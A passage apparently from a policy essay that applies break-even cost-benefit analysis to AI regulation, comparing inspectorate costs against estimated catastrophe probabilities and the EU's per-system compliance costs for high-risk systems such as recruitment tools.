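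If the yearly chance of this disaster is below 0.05 per cent, preventing it wouldn't by itself justify the cost of even perfect inspectors. An analyst who is confident that the chance is that low can reject the inspectorate without knowing how good the inspectors are.

Trials can provide evidence about the share of disasters that inspectors would prevent. Suppose private auditors miss 60 per cent of planted flaws and public inspectors miss 40 per cent, so that inspectors miss a third fewer. If this also meant a third fewer disasters, the inspectorate would break even at a yearly chance of disaster of 0.15 per cent. The inference from planted flaws to disasters is uncertain, but researchers can test and criticise it, which they can't do with a bare guess that inspectors would reduce the yearly chance by 0.05 percentage points.

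The chance of a disaster is harder to estimate. For most risks, the experts in the Delphi study put it at 10 per cent or more within five years without new measures. A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year if the risk is constant. If a catastrophe caused $100 billion in losses, inspectors would have to prevent about 2.4 per cent of such catastrophes for the inspectorate to break even. If the experts' estimate were ten times too high, inspectors would have to prevent about a quarter. If it were a hundred times too high, the inspectorate could not break even. The required share would also be higher if many of the catastrophes came from developers outside the inspectorate's jurisdiction.

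Break-even analysis is easier to apply to the EU's high-risk systems, because there would be thousands of them and each costs little to check. On the Commission's figures, compliance and an outside review cost at most €14,500 for an average system, excluding the user's yearly spending on human oversight. If a biased recruitment system did €290,000 of harm, the rules would break even by preventing that harm in one system out of 20. Researchers could test whether the rules achieve this by comparing a sample of regulated systems with unregulated ones.

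Officials who do not want to put a price on discrimination can instead divide the cost of the rules by the number of people protected. If the rules spared an average of 29 applicants per system from unfair rejection, the cost would be €500 for each applicant spared. Officials would then only have to judge whether sparing one person is worth at least that much.
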